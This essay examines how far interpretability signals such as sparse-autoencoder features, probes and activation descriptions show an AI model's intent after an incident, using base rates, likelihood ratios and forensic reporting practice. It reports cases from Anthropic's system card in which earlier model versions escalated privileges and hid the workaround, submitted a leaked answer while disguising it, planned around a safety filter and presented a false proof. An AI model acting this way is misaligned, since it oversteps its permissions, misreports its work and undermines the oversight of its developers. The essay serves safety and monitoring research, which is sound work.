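# Comparing the internal activity behind a harmful AI output with activity in ordinary use

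## The question and the internal signals it is asked about

A large language model writes text one fragment at a time, computing each fragment by passing long lists of numbers through many stages of arithmetic. Interpretability research tries to make sense of those intermediate numbers. Developers have begun to use it when a model has broken a rule or caused harm. They go back over the episode, measure the model's internal activity and report which recognisable concepts were active. Such a finding suggests an explanation, for instance that the model knew it was deceiving someone, but it supports that explanation only weakly until somebody measures how often the same activity occurs when nothing goes wrong.

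### Two cover-ups

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the abilities and safety tests of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It contains two episodes that clearly raise the problem. In both, an earlier version of the model was working inside the company through Claude Code, a tool that lets the model read files and run commands on a computer. Anthropic says it found no clear case of a cover-up in the final version.

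In the permissions episode, the model needed to edit files it did not have permission to edit. After a long search, it found a way to act with privileges it was not supposed to have, and it designed the workaround to remove itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model gave an innocent reason for the removal, which Anthropic calls technically plausible. But features that Anthropic associates with strategic manipulation were active as the model ran the cleanup commands. A feature for concealed or deceptive actions was also active while it wrote the line that triggered the workaround. A second tool, which turns internal activity into text, produced the description "cleanup to avoid detection" for the step.

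In the leaked-answer episode, the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they held the answer to its task. An overly broad search query returned the answer anyway. The model submitted the leaked figure without disclosing this and widened the margin of error around it, reasoning in writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active at that point. The summary that opens the alignment chapter of Anthropic's card describes what appears to be the same episode differently. In that version, the model tries to solve the problem independently after seeing the answer, and takes care that its result is not too accurate. Both accounts describe concealment, but they differ on whether the model simply copied the number.

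For these features, Anthropic shows a transcript excerpt with highlighting where the feature was active, the texts from a large collection that activate it most strongly, and the output words it makes more likely. None of this shows how often a feature fires, and the text and captions of the chapter on model internals give no rate for the concealment and manipulation features in ordinary sessions.

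According to the card, automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. But that is the rate of the behaviour, and the internal signal could be very common even if the behaviour is very rare. Anthropic nevertheless concludes from the features that these versions of the model "were aware their actions were deceptive", even where the model's own words left this unclear.

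The leaked-answer episode contains a partial comparison. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the over-broad query, but features for cheating and for holding privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared, so they were not active all the time. However, the model was also writing openly about how to avoid looking suspicious, and a feature for avoiding suspicion would be expected to respond to such a passage whoever wrote it. The features matter more in the permissions episode, where the written comment was innocent. One would want to know whether the same features also activate when a model cleans up temporary files at the end of a legitimate job.

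Anthropic ran a similar check for a different signal, measuring how often the model internally represented that it was being tested without mentioning it. In simulated test conversations, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of a test, mostly unspoken. As a control, the company examined 465 transcripts of internal Claude Code use, with about 2,700 turns, and found unspoken awareness in seven turns, roughly 0.3%.

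### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it passes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the list. The list at a given layer and token is called an activation. It contains what the model has computed at that point, in a form that people cannot read.

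The obvious way in would be to look at single neurons, the individual units that do the computing. This works poorly. As *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. A common hypothesis is that models store concepts as directions in the space of activations, and that they fit in more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that are almost, though not quite, perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool trained to recover those directions. It approximates an activation x as a weighted sum,

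x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f(x) is the strength with which that feature is active. The strength comes from a simple rule, fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ): the SAE compares the activation with a learned pattern wᵢ and returns zero unless the match is good enough. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt activation and also the total strength of the active features, which pushes the SAE to describe each activation with few of them.

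In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. Together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

The features have no names after training, so researchers name them, mostly by reading the examples that activate them most strongly. For a feature that Templeton and colleagues labelled secrecy or discreetness, these include film dialogue about black ops, a remark about giving money to a synagogue under a pseudonym, and a complaint about secret court orders. Their "treacherous turns" feature responds to text about a company that brings in advertisements once it dominates its market, and about a prosecutor who goes back on his word. These labels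 are fair descriptions of ordinary texts about human conduct, but they do not distinguish a model that is deceiving someone from one that is reading or writing about deception. The paper warns against confusing the two, and notes that a feature for dangerous AI might be active because the model is explaining that its training made it harmless.

Anthropic met the same ambiguity in 2026. In another Claude Code session, a safety filter blocked the model from adding a risky setting to a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Features for secrecy and policy violation fired, although the text mentioned neither. The text descriptions of the model's activations, however, presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model getting around a check and did not show that the model thought this was wrong. That is a weaker reading than the one it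 gave to the concealment features in the cover-ups, and it is hard to see how an investigator could choose between the two readings from a feature's firing. Such features do sometimes fire harmlessly. When Anthropic used them to screen training transcripts, it had to discard groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.

Labels also become less accurate as activation weakens. When Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 activations of each of four features against the proposed label, strong activations fitted well and weak ones less well. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature responded faintly to other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transport infrastructure responded faintly to mechanical instructions about which holes to put a part through. Reporting that a feature "was active" is therefore not very informative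 without its strength.

The opposite error, in which a concept is present but has no corresponding feature, is harder to measure. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using artificial data built from 16,384 known features. It scores each learned feature as a detector for the true feature it matches best, using precision (the share of its firings in which the true feature is present) and recall (the share of the true feature's appearances that it detects). Nobody has comparable ground truth for concealment in a commercial model.

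A strongly active feature may also have no bearing on the question being investigated. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) tested the 512 most active features of an SAE for information about a text's sentiment (favourable or unfavourable). It compared each feature with a knockoff, a synthetic decoy built to resemble the feature statistically while carrying no extra information about the sentiment. Only 25% of the features passed the test. Their activation rates ranged from 5% to 74%, so a feature that fires often may still be informative.

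### Probes, emotion vectors and persona vectors

With a linear probe, the researcher chooses the concept first. She collects examples in which it is present and examples in which it is absent, and looks for a direction that separates their activations. The simplest method is to take the average activation of the examples with the concept and subtract the average activation of those without it. The probe's score for a new activation is how far that activation extends along the resulting direction.

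The direction also captures any other differences between the two sets of examples. If the deceptive examples are also longer or more dramatic, the probe will partly respond to length and drama. Anthropic built a probe for evaluation awareness by contrasting prompts that included an open statement that they were tests with prompts that described the same situations without that statement. It found that the probe was somewhat noisy and correlated only weakly with the judgements it drew from text descriptions. The result can be worse with very few examples. Templeton and colleagues made probes from the same handful of texts they had used to find certain SAE features, and they could not tell what any of the probes was responding to from the examples that activated it most strongly.

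Emotion vectors and persona vectors are related kinds of direction. Anthropic derives an emotion vector from activations on stories whose characters feel the emotion, and a persona vector from samples produced by models instructed to act out different personalities. A "fear" vector made this way represents fear as it appears in stories, and nothing in the method ties it to the model's own state. For example, Anthropic found that representations of negative emotion are strongly active when a user is in distress, as one would expect if the model is attending to the user. Anthropic compared the turns before destructive actions with harmless turns in similar transcripts for these two kinds of vector, but not for the concealment features.

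### Circuits

Features, probes and vectors indicate that something is present at one place in the model. A circuit is a set of internal components and the connections through which they jointly produce a behaviour, so describing a circuit identifies which of the things present the model used. Researchers often approximate a circuit with an attribution graph. They estimate how much the score of a particular output would change if each feature became slightly stronger or weaker, and draw the features with the largest effects.

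In an example from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculating tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. An attribution graph showed that features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the question, and that this early answer influenced the reply more than the tool's output did.

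The features most active in a model can differ greatly from those that most affect its output. When Templeton and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer. Attribution identified eight of those ten, though they call the example somewhat cherry-picked. An attribution graph is still an estimate for one output, relative to an alternative the researcher chose. It also misses whatever its underlying SAE misses. For the two cover-ups, Anthropic describes active features but not a circuit.

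### Text descriptions of activations

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in text instead of using a fixed dictionary. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer (AV) receives a single activation and writes a short description of it. The activation reconstructor produces an estimate of the activation from that description alone. Researchers train the two models together to make the estimate as close as possible to the original. The "AV explanations" in the Mythos Preview card are descriptions written by an AV.

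Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. Their NLAs score between 0.6 and 0.8. This training does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable. To keep the text readable, the researchers first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text.

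The descriptions contain false details at a substantial rate, and more training did not lower it. Given a passage on Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. General themes were right more often than specifics, and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic similarly treats a concept as solidly established when it appears consistently in the AV's descriptions. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the input text, because there is no comparable record of what the model was intending.

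The same paper also raises the concern that the AV might infer more than the activation contains. The AV is itself a capable language model, so if it picks up "exploit" and "cleanup" from an activation, it could add "to avoid detection" on its own. It never sees the transcript, which limits how much it can guess but doesn't rule this out. SAEs and probes are simple linear operations, so they have less capacity to add content that isn't in the activation.

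The tools sometimes give conflicting results. In one training episode, Mythos Preview deleted a test file, and AV descriptions on about a tenth of the tokens referred to how a grader would judge the work. Anthropic found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. It accepted the descriptions and suggested that its SAE was too small to have learned the feature. That is quite possible, given the missing London boroughs, but it also means that Anthropic did not count the lack of a feature as evidence against the descriptions.

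### What has to be measured

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran their NLA on 50 ordinary Claude Code transcripts, looking for signs that the model believed it was being evaluated. Two transcripts came up positive. The researchers read them and found that both were conversations about designing evaluations, a harmless topic that explained why the concept was present.

A concealment feature might behave in the same way when a programmer asks for help keeping a password out of a log file. How much that would matter depends partly on how common harmless firings are compared with cover-ups. Suppose the feature fired in only one harmless transcript in a thousand. Since cover-ups turned up in fewer than one transcript in a million, there would still be at least a thousand harmless firings for every cover-up. In the two episodes themselves, nobody doubts that the model hid something. The features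 are meant to show whether it represented its conduct as deceptive. To judge that, an investigator has to compare how probable the firing is under this explanation and under a rival one, which statisticians express as a likelihood ratio. For any internal signal offered as evidence about an incident, an investigator therefore needs to know what share of the occasions on which it fires are harmful, and whether it fires less often when the suspected explanation is false.

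## How firing rates become evidence

Both comparisons start from counts. An investigator sets a threshold above which the signal is said to fire, then sorts past cases into four groups by whether people had judged them harmful and whether the signal fired. The invented figures below are for a million transcripts, 100 of them harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal fires | 90 | 19,998 | 20,088 |
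| Signal silent | 10 | 979,902 | 979,912 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The incident firing rate is the share of harmful transcripts in which the signal fires, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The benign firing rate is the share of harmless transcripts in which it fires, here 19,998 out of 999,900, or 2%. Dividing 90% by 2% gives a likelihood ratio of 45, so the signal is 45 times as likely to fire in a harmful transcript as in a harmless one.

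That sounds like an excellent detector, yet only 90 of the 20,088 firings come from harmful transcripts, which is about 0.45%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, explains the gap. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

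One transcript in 10,000 is harmful, so the odds before the signal fires (the prior odds) are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 45 gives 45 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.45%. Harm is now about 45 times as probable as before, but still very unlikely. In a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless transcripts, about 98% of the signal's firings would be correct. A developer who reports only the 98% figure is describing the mix of transcripts in the test set as much as the signal.

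A signal's failure to fire is also evidence. This signal does not fire in 10% of harmful transcripts and 98% of harmless ones, a ratio of about 0.1, so a transcript in which it does not fire has roughly one chance in 98,000 of being harmful.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Computer security has the same problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small network whose computers write a million log records a day. It assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. If a detector catches all of these and raises a false alarm on 1 harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of the intrusive records, that share drops only to 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only 2% of alarms are real, even with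 perfect detection.

Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. He also doubted that security staff would keep responding to an alarm that was wrong half the time, though he had to rely on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. The same arithmetic applies to a developer that monitors its model with an internal signal. In the invented example, raising the incident firing rate from 90% to 100% would raise the share of harmful firings from 0.45% to 0.50%. Cutting the benign firing rate from 2% to 0.02% would instead raise that share to 31%.

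In the example, a transcript in which the signal fired has a more than 99% chance of being harmless, even though the benign firing rate is only 2%. The 2% is easy to mistake for that chance, an error lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. A prosecutor commits it by arguing that, because only one innocent person in 10,000 would match the traces at the scene, a matching defendant has only a one in 10,000 chance of being innocent. But in a city of a million people, about a hundred innocent residents would match.

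Forensic scientists call the error transposing the conditional, and they have rules against it. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2015), in its guideline for evaluative reporting, tells experts to report how probable their findings are under each explanation, not how probable an explanation is given the findings. The latter depends on all the other evidence, which is for the court to weigh. The error is hard to spot. *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory* (Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment in which lawyers were shown several scales for reporting evidence. One of the scales graded the explanations instead of the findings, and none of the lawyers noticed that this was illogical.

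Anthropic's conclusion that its models "were aware their actions were deceptive" is a claim about what explains the evidence. Under the forensic rules, an expert would instead have had to say how much more likely the concealment features are to fire if the model was aware than if it was not. A developer investigating its own model cannot follow these rules completely, because it has no court to decide whether the model was aware and often has to decide that itself. But it can state its prior, so that readers with a different one can redo the calculation.

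### When the harm is already known

After an incident, the investigators already know that the transcript belongs in the harmful column, so the prior of 1 in 10,000 no longer matters. They disagree about why the harm occurred. The model may have recognised a rule and broken it, which is a knowing breach, or it may have misread the rule or not realised that it applied, which is an honest mistake. The table puts both in the same column if they did the same damage, so adding more transcripts would not help to tell them apart.

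The relevant likelihood ratio compares the explanations directly:

probability of firing in a knowing breach ÷ probability of firing in an honest mistake

If the signal fires in 90% of knowing breaches and 60% of honest mistakes, the ratio is 1.5. An investigator who thought the two explanations equally likely should then put the probability of a knowing breach at 60%. If she had instead used the 2% firing rate from benign use, she would have put it at 98%.

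Both of these rates can be correct for the same signal. Most ordinary transcripts contain no blocked command, permission error or workaround, so a feature related to getting around restrictions has little to respond to. A transcript of an honest mistake about permissions contains all three, because a model that mistakenly treats an override as allowed still has to process the setting, the refusal and the override. Such cases barely affect the overall benign firing rate because they are a tiny part of the traffic. Choosing harmless cases so that enough of these are included is a separate problem.

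The meaning of the prior has also changed to the probability of a knowing breach given everything else about the incident, including the model's instructions, its commands and what it wrote. An investigator could therefore count the same evidence twice. In the leaked-answer episode, she would reasonably raise her prior after reading the model's open remarks about its error range. If the feature for avoiding suspicion was almost certain to respond to those remarks under either explanation, its ratio is close to 1 and it adds almost no further evidence.

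The result therefore depends largely on the choice of rival explanation, and an investigator can easily mislead herself when choosing it. ENFSI warns against choosing the alternative that makes the ratio largest. For a defendant, that may be the claim that he had nothing to do with the matter, which would make almost any trace look damning. An investigator studying a language model would make the same error if she compared an incident with ordinary traffic when the real alternative is an honest mistake.

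One of ENFSI's examples closely resembles the problem with features. A laboratory finds a victim's DNA on the hands of a man accused of a sexual assault, and he says it came from ordinary social contact. Nobody disputes that the DNA is the victim's. If the laboratory reported an enormous likelihood ratio for it being the victim's and not some unrelated person's, a court could easily mistake that number for proof of the assault. The useful comparison is between the amount of DNA an assault would leave and the amount social contact would leave, even if the data on this are much poorer. Similarly, researchers may have excellent evidence that a feature responds to concealment and to little else, but when a model is writing code that hides something, there may be no dispute that the concept is present.

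ENFSI also asks experts to write down, before the examination, what they would expect to find under each explanation and with what probability. It notes that a likelihood ratio covers only the two explanations it compares, and both may be false. In the session with the blocked setting, for example, Anthropic's reading was that the model may have thought it was entitled to get round the check, which is neither a knowing breach nor a simple mistake. Suppose the invented signal also fires in 90% of cases where the model thinks this, and that all three explanations start out equally likely. If the signal fires, the probability of a knowing breach then rises only from 33% to 37.5%.

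### Reverse inference in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have been arguing about this kind of inference for two decades. Brain scans show which regions are more active during one task than another. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack criticised the practice of inferring a mental process from an active brain region, which he called reverse inference. In one of his examples, researchers found more activity in the striatum, a region linked with reward, when rats suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding. The argument is valid only if nothing except reward activates the striatum.

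The press has made bolder claims. One, quoted in Poldrack's slides *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, was that voters who disliked the politician John Edwards felt disgust at his picture, "evidenced by increased activity in the insula". But parts of the insula are active in almost any task that requires working towards a goal.

Poldrack tried to measure how much evidence reverse inference provides, rather than dismissing it as worthless. He checked the well-known link between language and Broca's area, a region on the left side of the brain, in BrainMap, a database with 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. Activity appeared in a 20-millimetre cube around the chosen point in 166 of the 869 comparisons that concerned language and 199 of the 2,353 that did not. These firing rates are 19% and 8.5%, a ratio of 2.3. Poldrack calls this likelihood ratio a Bayes factor,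 which is the odds after the evidence divided by the odds before it. If the probability that a comparison concerns language starts at 50%, activity in the region raises it to 69%.

So the region was more than twice as likely to be active in a language comparison as in other comparisons, yet more than half of its activations came from comparisons unrelated to language. The ratio also depended on how precisely the region was defined. It was 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube and 1.7 for a 40-millimetre cube. This suggests that narrow features might be better evidence than broad ones, though data on brain regions cannot establish that for language models.

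Poldrack pointed out that these estimates have serious limits. BrainMap sorts experiments into coarse categories such as language or memory, and an experiment in one category can involve many mental processes. He also asked how much the selection of studies for the database biases the estimates. His comparison group is all the experiments outside the language category, which makes it similar to ordinary traffic. To tell whether a task involved language or, say, working memory, a researcher would need the firing rate for working memory in particular.

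Poldrack later wrote that such base rates had been hard to obtain until recently. Neurosynth, presented in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues, 2011), made them much easier to get. It automatically collects published results and links them to the psychological terms in the articles. *AuthorSynth*, a paper on a tool that uses the same data, explains that Neurosynth builds a two-by-two table for every small volume of the brain, counting articles by whether they report activity there and whether they use a given term. The version used in that paper covered 5,809 articles. A database roughly like this is missing for the features of commercial language models, although a word in an article is a crude indicator of what happened in a volunteer's mind.

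Researchers still disagreed about what the rates showed. In 2015 Lieberman and Eisenberger used Neurosynth to claim that one region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, is selective for pain. Yarkoni rejected the claim in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*. After they replied, he maintained in *Still not selective* that nothing in Neurosynth supported any of their major conclusions. The dispute arose partly because "selective" can mean different things. Lieberman and Eisenberger had found that pain was the best single inference from activity in the region. But the most probable explanation can still be improbable if there are many others and each accounts for some of the activity.

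In an article published alongside Poldrack's, Henson (2006) recommended a more direct way of using brain activity, which he called forward inference. Researchers find an experiment in which two theories predict different patterns of activity, then see which pattern appears. In a dispute about one incident, investigators would look for a measurement for which the rival explanations predict different results.

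### Two readings of the same activations

A dispute over Claude Mythos Preview shows how this could work. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) gives two explanations for what Anthropic's emotion vectors measure. The first is that the model has internal states that work like emotions and drive its behaviour. The second is that the model represents its situation, such as whether its options are running out, whether anyone is monitoring it and whether it can undo its actions. In that case, the emotion vectors respond because people describe such situations in emotional language, and emotions do not drive the model's behaviour.

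In one of Anthropic's episodes, the model had to prove something that could not be proved. The "desperate" vector rose while the model made genuine attempts, fell when it settled on a trivial trick, and rose again briefly when it doubted that the trick would succeed. Vectors for hope and satisfaction then became dominant as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof. Desperation may have pushed the model into cheating if the vectors measure functional emotions, but if they measure situations, they tracked the change from having no way forward to having one. Both explanations predict the rise and the fall, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. The ratio would be the same even if the "desperate" vector almost never became active in ordinary use.

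Peiris nevertheless thinks that the published results favour the second explanation. Steering with emotion vectors for negative states such as paranoia made the model deliberate more and act less destructively, but so did steering with a vector for perfectionism, a personality trait rather than an emotion. Peiris also cites earlier work by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found that adding the desperation vector to Claude Sonnet 4.5 led to more cheating without any visible desperation in the text. In the impossible proof, satisfaction rose although the model had achieved nothing.

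The effect of perfectionism is hard to explain by emotion alone. The satisfaction is easier to explain, since people also feel satisfied with wrong answers that they believe or have talked themselves into. Peiris fairly objects that the emotional explanation becomes very hard to refute if its defenders can assign a different emotion to each kind of misbehaviour. But the rival explanation, based on situations, has a similar weakness, because Peiris identified the situations after seeing how the vectors behaved, and nobody has yet measured the model's representation of a situation independently.

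The proposed test uses the two cover-ups, for which Anthropic published SAE features and text descriptions but no emotion vectors. For the impossible proof and similar task failures, it published emotion vectors but no SAE features. In the permissions episode, the text descriptions mention "escalating excitement" while the model was building its workaround, then become purely strategic once it was hiding the workaround. According to Peiris, the emotional explanation predicts that emotion vectors stay active in both phases, while the situational one predicts that they go flat during the concealment. A flat result would be many times more probable under the situational explanation, provided that defenders of the emotional one accept this prediction and do not reply that concealment is calm. Peiris also suggests checking when features for cheating become active. If they do so before the desperation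 vector rises, or at the same time, that would suggest that the desperation accompanies the cheating and does not cause it.

Flat emotion vectors would show that something relevant to the concealment lies outside what they measure, but Peiris accepts that identifying it would require experiments that intervene in the model.

### Signals that come in degrees

So far the signal has either fired or not, but features and probes produce a strength, and a threshold discards most of that information. Suppose a probe's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for honest mistakes and on 2 for knowing breaches. With a threshold of 1, the probe fires in 84% of knowing breaches and 16% of honest mistakes, a ratio of 5.3. For a single incident with a known score, the better measure is how common that particular score is under each explanation, which is the ratio of the heights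 of the two curves at that point. With these curves, a score s has a likelihood ratio of e^(2s − 2):

| Score in the incident | Likelihood ratio for a knowing breach |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 55 |

If an investigator reports that the probe fired and that firing has a ratio of 5.3, she overstates her evidence more than fourfold when the score is 1.1 and understates it tenfold when the score is 3.

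Researchers often summarise a probe's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The probe in the example has an AUC of 0.92. The AUC is useful for choosing between probes, but it averages over all scores, so it is the same whether an incident scored 1.1 or 3. It also depends on which negative cases the researchers used. A probe with an AUC of 0.99 when the negative cases are ordinary traffic may do little better than guessing when they are honest mistakes.

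The ratio also need not keep rising with the score. The texts that most strongly activated the secrecy feature found by Templeton and colleagues were ordinary human writing about secrets. A very high score could therefore mean the model is reading or writing a spy story, while a moderate score could mean it is hiding something. The only way to find out is to measure the ratio at different scores, and very high scores are rare, so the margins of error there are wide.

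Investigators usually have several signals, but they can multiply the signals' ratios only if the signals are independent under each explanation, meaning that once the explanation is fixed, one signal firing does not make another more likely. Five independent features with a ratio of 3 each would give a combined ratio of 243. But features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion probably respond to much the same passages, and a text description derived from the same activation is not independent evidence either. If the five features always fire together, the combined ratio is still 3.

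### Putting the ratio into words

Few readers of incident reports are used to likelihood ratios. Forensic laboratories have met the same difficulty in court, and many translate the number into a standard phrase that describes how strongly the findings support one explanation over a stated alternative. Ian Evett suggested a scale of such phrases in 1987, according to SWGDAM, an American working group on DNA analysis. ENFSI gives one as an illustration, and Marquis and colleagues drew up another for their laboratory in Lausanne.

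| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI | Marquis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Weak (from 2) | Weak or limited |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | Strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | Very strong |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong | Extremely strong |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong | Extremely strong |

So a ratio of 5,000 is "strong" on one forensic scale and "very strong" on the other. The disagreement with other fields is larger, since Poldrack used a convention, attributed to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, under which anything above 10 is strong evidence. The ratio of 45 from the invented table would be strong under that convention and moderate on both forensic scales. The ratio of 1.5 for a knowing breach against an honest mistake is weak at best on all three.

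Marquis and colleagues support verbal scales only as a stopgap, and they collect several objections to them. In several experiments, lay readers took phrases to be stronger or weaker than the experts meant. Psychology students who rated the terms of an American board of forensic dentists understood them in completely the opposite way from what the board intended. Weak support is especially likely to be misread, because readers tend to take "weak support for the prosecution" as evidence for the defence. Readers also cannot combine "moderate" evidence from one source with "weak" evidence from another, because words cannot be multiplied. And the word "weak" suggests that the evidence is useless, although a ratio of 10 may settle a case that was already close to decided.

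Their main remedy is to print the number and to show what it does to a range of priors, without choosing a prior on the reader's behalf. For a knowing breach, with the two ratios used above, such a table would look like this:

| Probability before the signal | After a ratio of 1.5 | After a ratio of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 83% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

They also recommend naming both explanations in every conclusion and adding a sentence on what the result does not mean. *Communicating uncertainty*, a guide from LRCFS, a forensic research centre at the University of Dundee, allows a range, such as "between 10 to 100 times", where a single figure would be too precise. An incident report following this advice might state that the signal is between one and two times as probable if the model knew it was breaking the rule as if it was honestly mistaken. The report would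 add that this does not make a knowing breach the probable explanation, since that also depends on the commands, the instructions and the rest of the transcript.

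## Counting firings and their margins of error

To calculate a likelihood ratio, an investigator needs two firing rates, and must make several decisions before measuring either. Depending on those decisions, the same feature in the same transcripts can have a firing rate of 0.003% or 5%. Small samples add further uncertainty.

### Units, thresholds and pooling

An SAE feature has a strength at every token, so an investigator can count the tokens, turns or whole transcripts in which it fires. Suppose she has 100 harmless transcripts of ten turns each, with 1,000 tokens per turn, and the feature fires on 30 of the million tokens. If those 30 tokens fall in six turns across five transcripts, the benign firing rate is 0.003% of tokens, 0.6% of turns or 5% of transcripts.

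Published rates use different units. Anthropic found unspoken test awareness in 0.3% of turns in ordinary Claude Code use. That was seven turns, which could have come from anywhere between one and seven of the 465 transcripts, so the rate per transcript was between 0.2% and 1.5%. The units also vary for rates of behaviour. Anthropic gave the rate of clear cover-ups by Mythos Preview per transcript. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, it reported that attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses by the model). If a transcript contained 100 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean that up to 1% of transcripts were affected.

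The right unit for counting firings depends on the claim. If the claim is that a feature fired as the model ran a forbidden command, the natural comparison is with turns in which the model ran permitted commands. A developer who wants to know how many sessions its staff would have to read needs the rate per transcript.

The threshold matters as much as the unit. The lowest threshold counts any activation above zero, including weak ones that often fit the feature's label poorly. A higher threshold lowers the benign firing rate, but usually lowers the incident firing rate too. An investigator who knows that the feature peaked at 8.3 in the incident could set the threshold at 8, which still counts the incident as a firing and makes the benign rate almost as low as possible. She should therefore choose the threshold before she sees how strongly the feature fired in the incident, or report the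 rates at several thresholds. She should also measure both rates on the same version of the model. Anthropic trained its SAE on one snapshot of Mythos Preview from the later stages of training, and ran its analyses on a variety of early versions. If 1% of transcripts exceed a threshold in one version, a different share may exceed it in another.

To decide whether a whole transcript counts as a firing, the investigator also has to combine thousands of strengths into one number. The simplest options are the maximum and the mean. If a feature has a strength of 50 on 20 tokens of a 10,000-token transcript and zero on the rest, its maximum is 50 and its mean is 0.1. A second transcript with a strength of 0.2 on every token has a higher mean, although the feature stays at a faint background level throughout. The maximum suits brief events such as a cover-up, which may take the model only a line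 or two of code, but a single odd token is enough to make the transcript count as a firing. Averaging the 20 strongest tokens, or requiring several strong tokens in a row, reduces that risk. A similar rule makes sense for the claims in text descriptions of activations.

### The effect of length

With the maximum, a longer transcript gives a signal more chances to fire. Suppose a signal fires at random on 1 token in 10,000, whatever the model is doing. The probability that it fires at least once in n tokens is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ:

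| Length of transcript | Share with at least one firing |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 9.5% |
| 10,000 tokens | 63% |
| 30,000 tokens | 95% |
| 100,000 tokens | Over 99.99% |

An investigator who compared 100,000-token incidents with harmless 1,000-token chats would find a likelihood ratio of about 10 even for a signal that contains no information. This is a realistic danger because a model that keeps looking for a way around an obstacle produces a long transcript. In the permissions episode, for example, the workaround came after a long search.

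Real features tend to fire in runs, as the model reads or writes a passage about one subject. The formula assumes that they fire at random, so it cannot correct for length by itself. If the firings in the example came in runs of 20 tokens, the feature would still fire on 1 in 10,000 tokens, but only about 5% of 10,000-token transcripts would contain a firing, instead of 63%. The reliable method is to measure the rate on harmless transcripts of the same length as the incident.

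If such transcripts are scarce, the investigator can cut windows of equal length from transcripts of different lengths. She might compare the 500 tokens before the harmful command with the 500 tokens before each of many harmless commands. She would then not count any firing outside those windows. In the permissions episode, a window around the line that triggered the workaround would exclude the features that fired during the cleanup.

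### Anthropic's monitoring pipeline

Anthropic used thresholds and maxima on a large scale when it monitored the training of Mythos Preview. It began with a list of concepts, including deception, distress, unsafe behaviour, awareness of being tested and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by unintended means). For each concept, an automated system built contrastive pairs, which are texts that differ in whether the concept is present, and used them to find the corresponding SAE features. Anthropic also added features that had looked notable in individual transcripts during its investigations.

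It then sampled training transcripts at regular intervals and recorded the highest strength that each feature reached in each transcript. The system flagged a transcript if that maximum was as high as the top 1% in a calibration set of transcripts. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. Anthropic removed the clusters in which the model being trained was only reading or writing fiction about the feature's concept. It filtered the rest for notable or concerning behaviour, and people reviewed the worst clusters.

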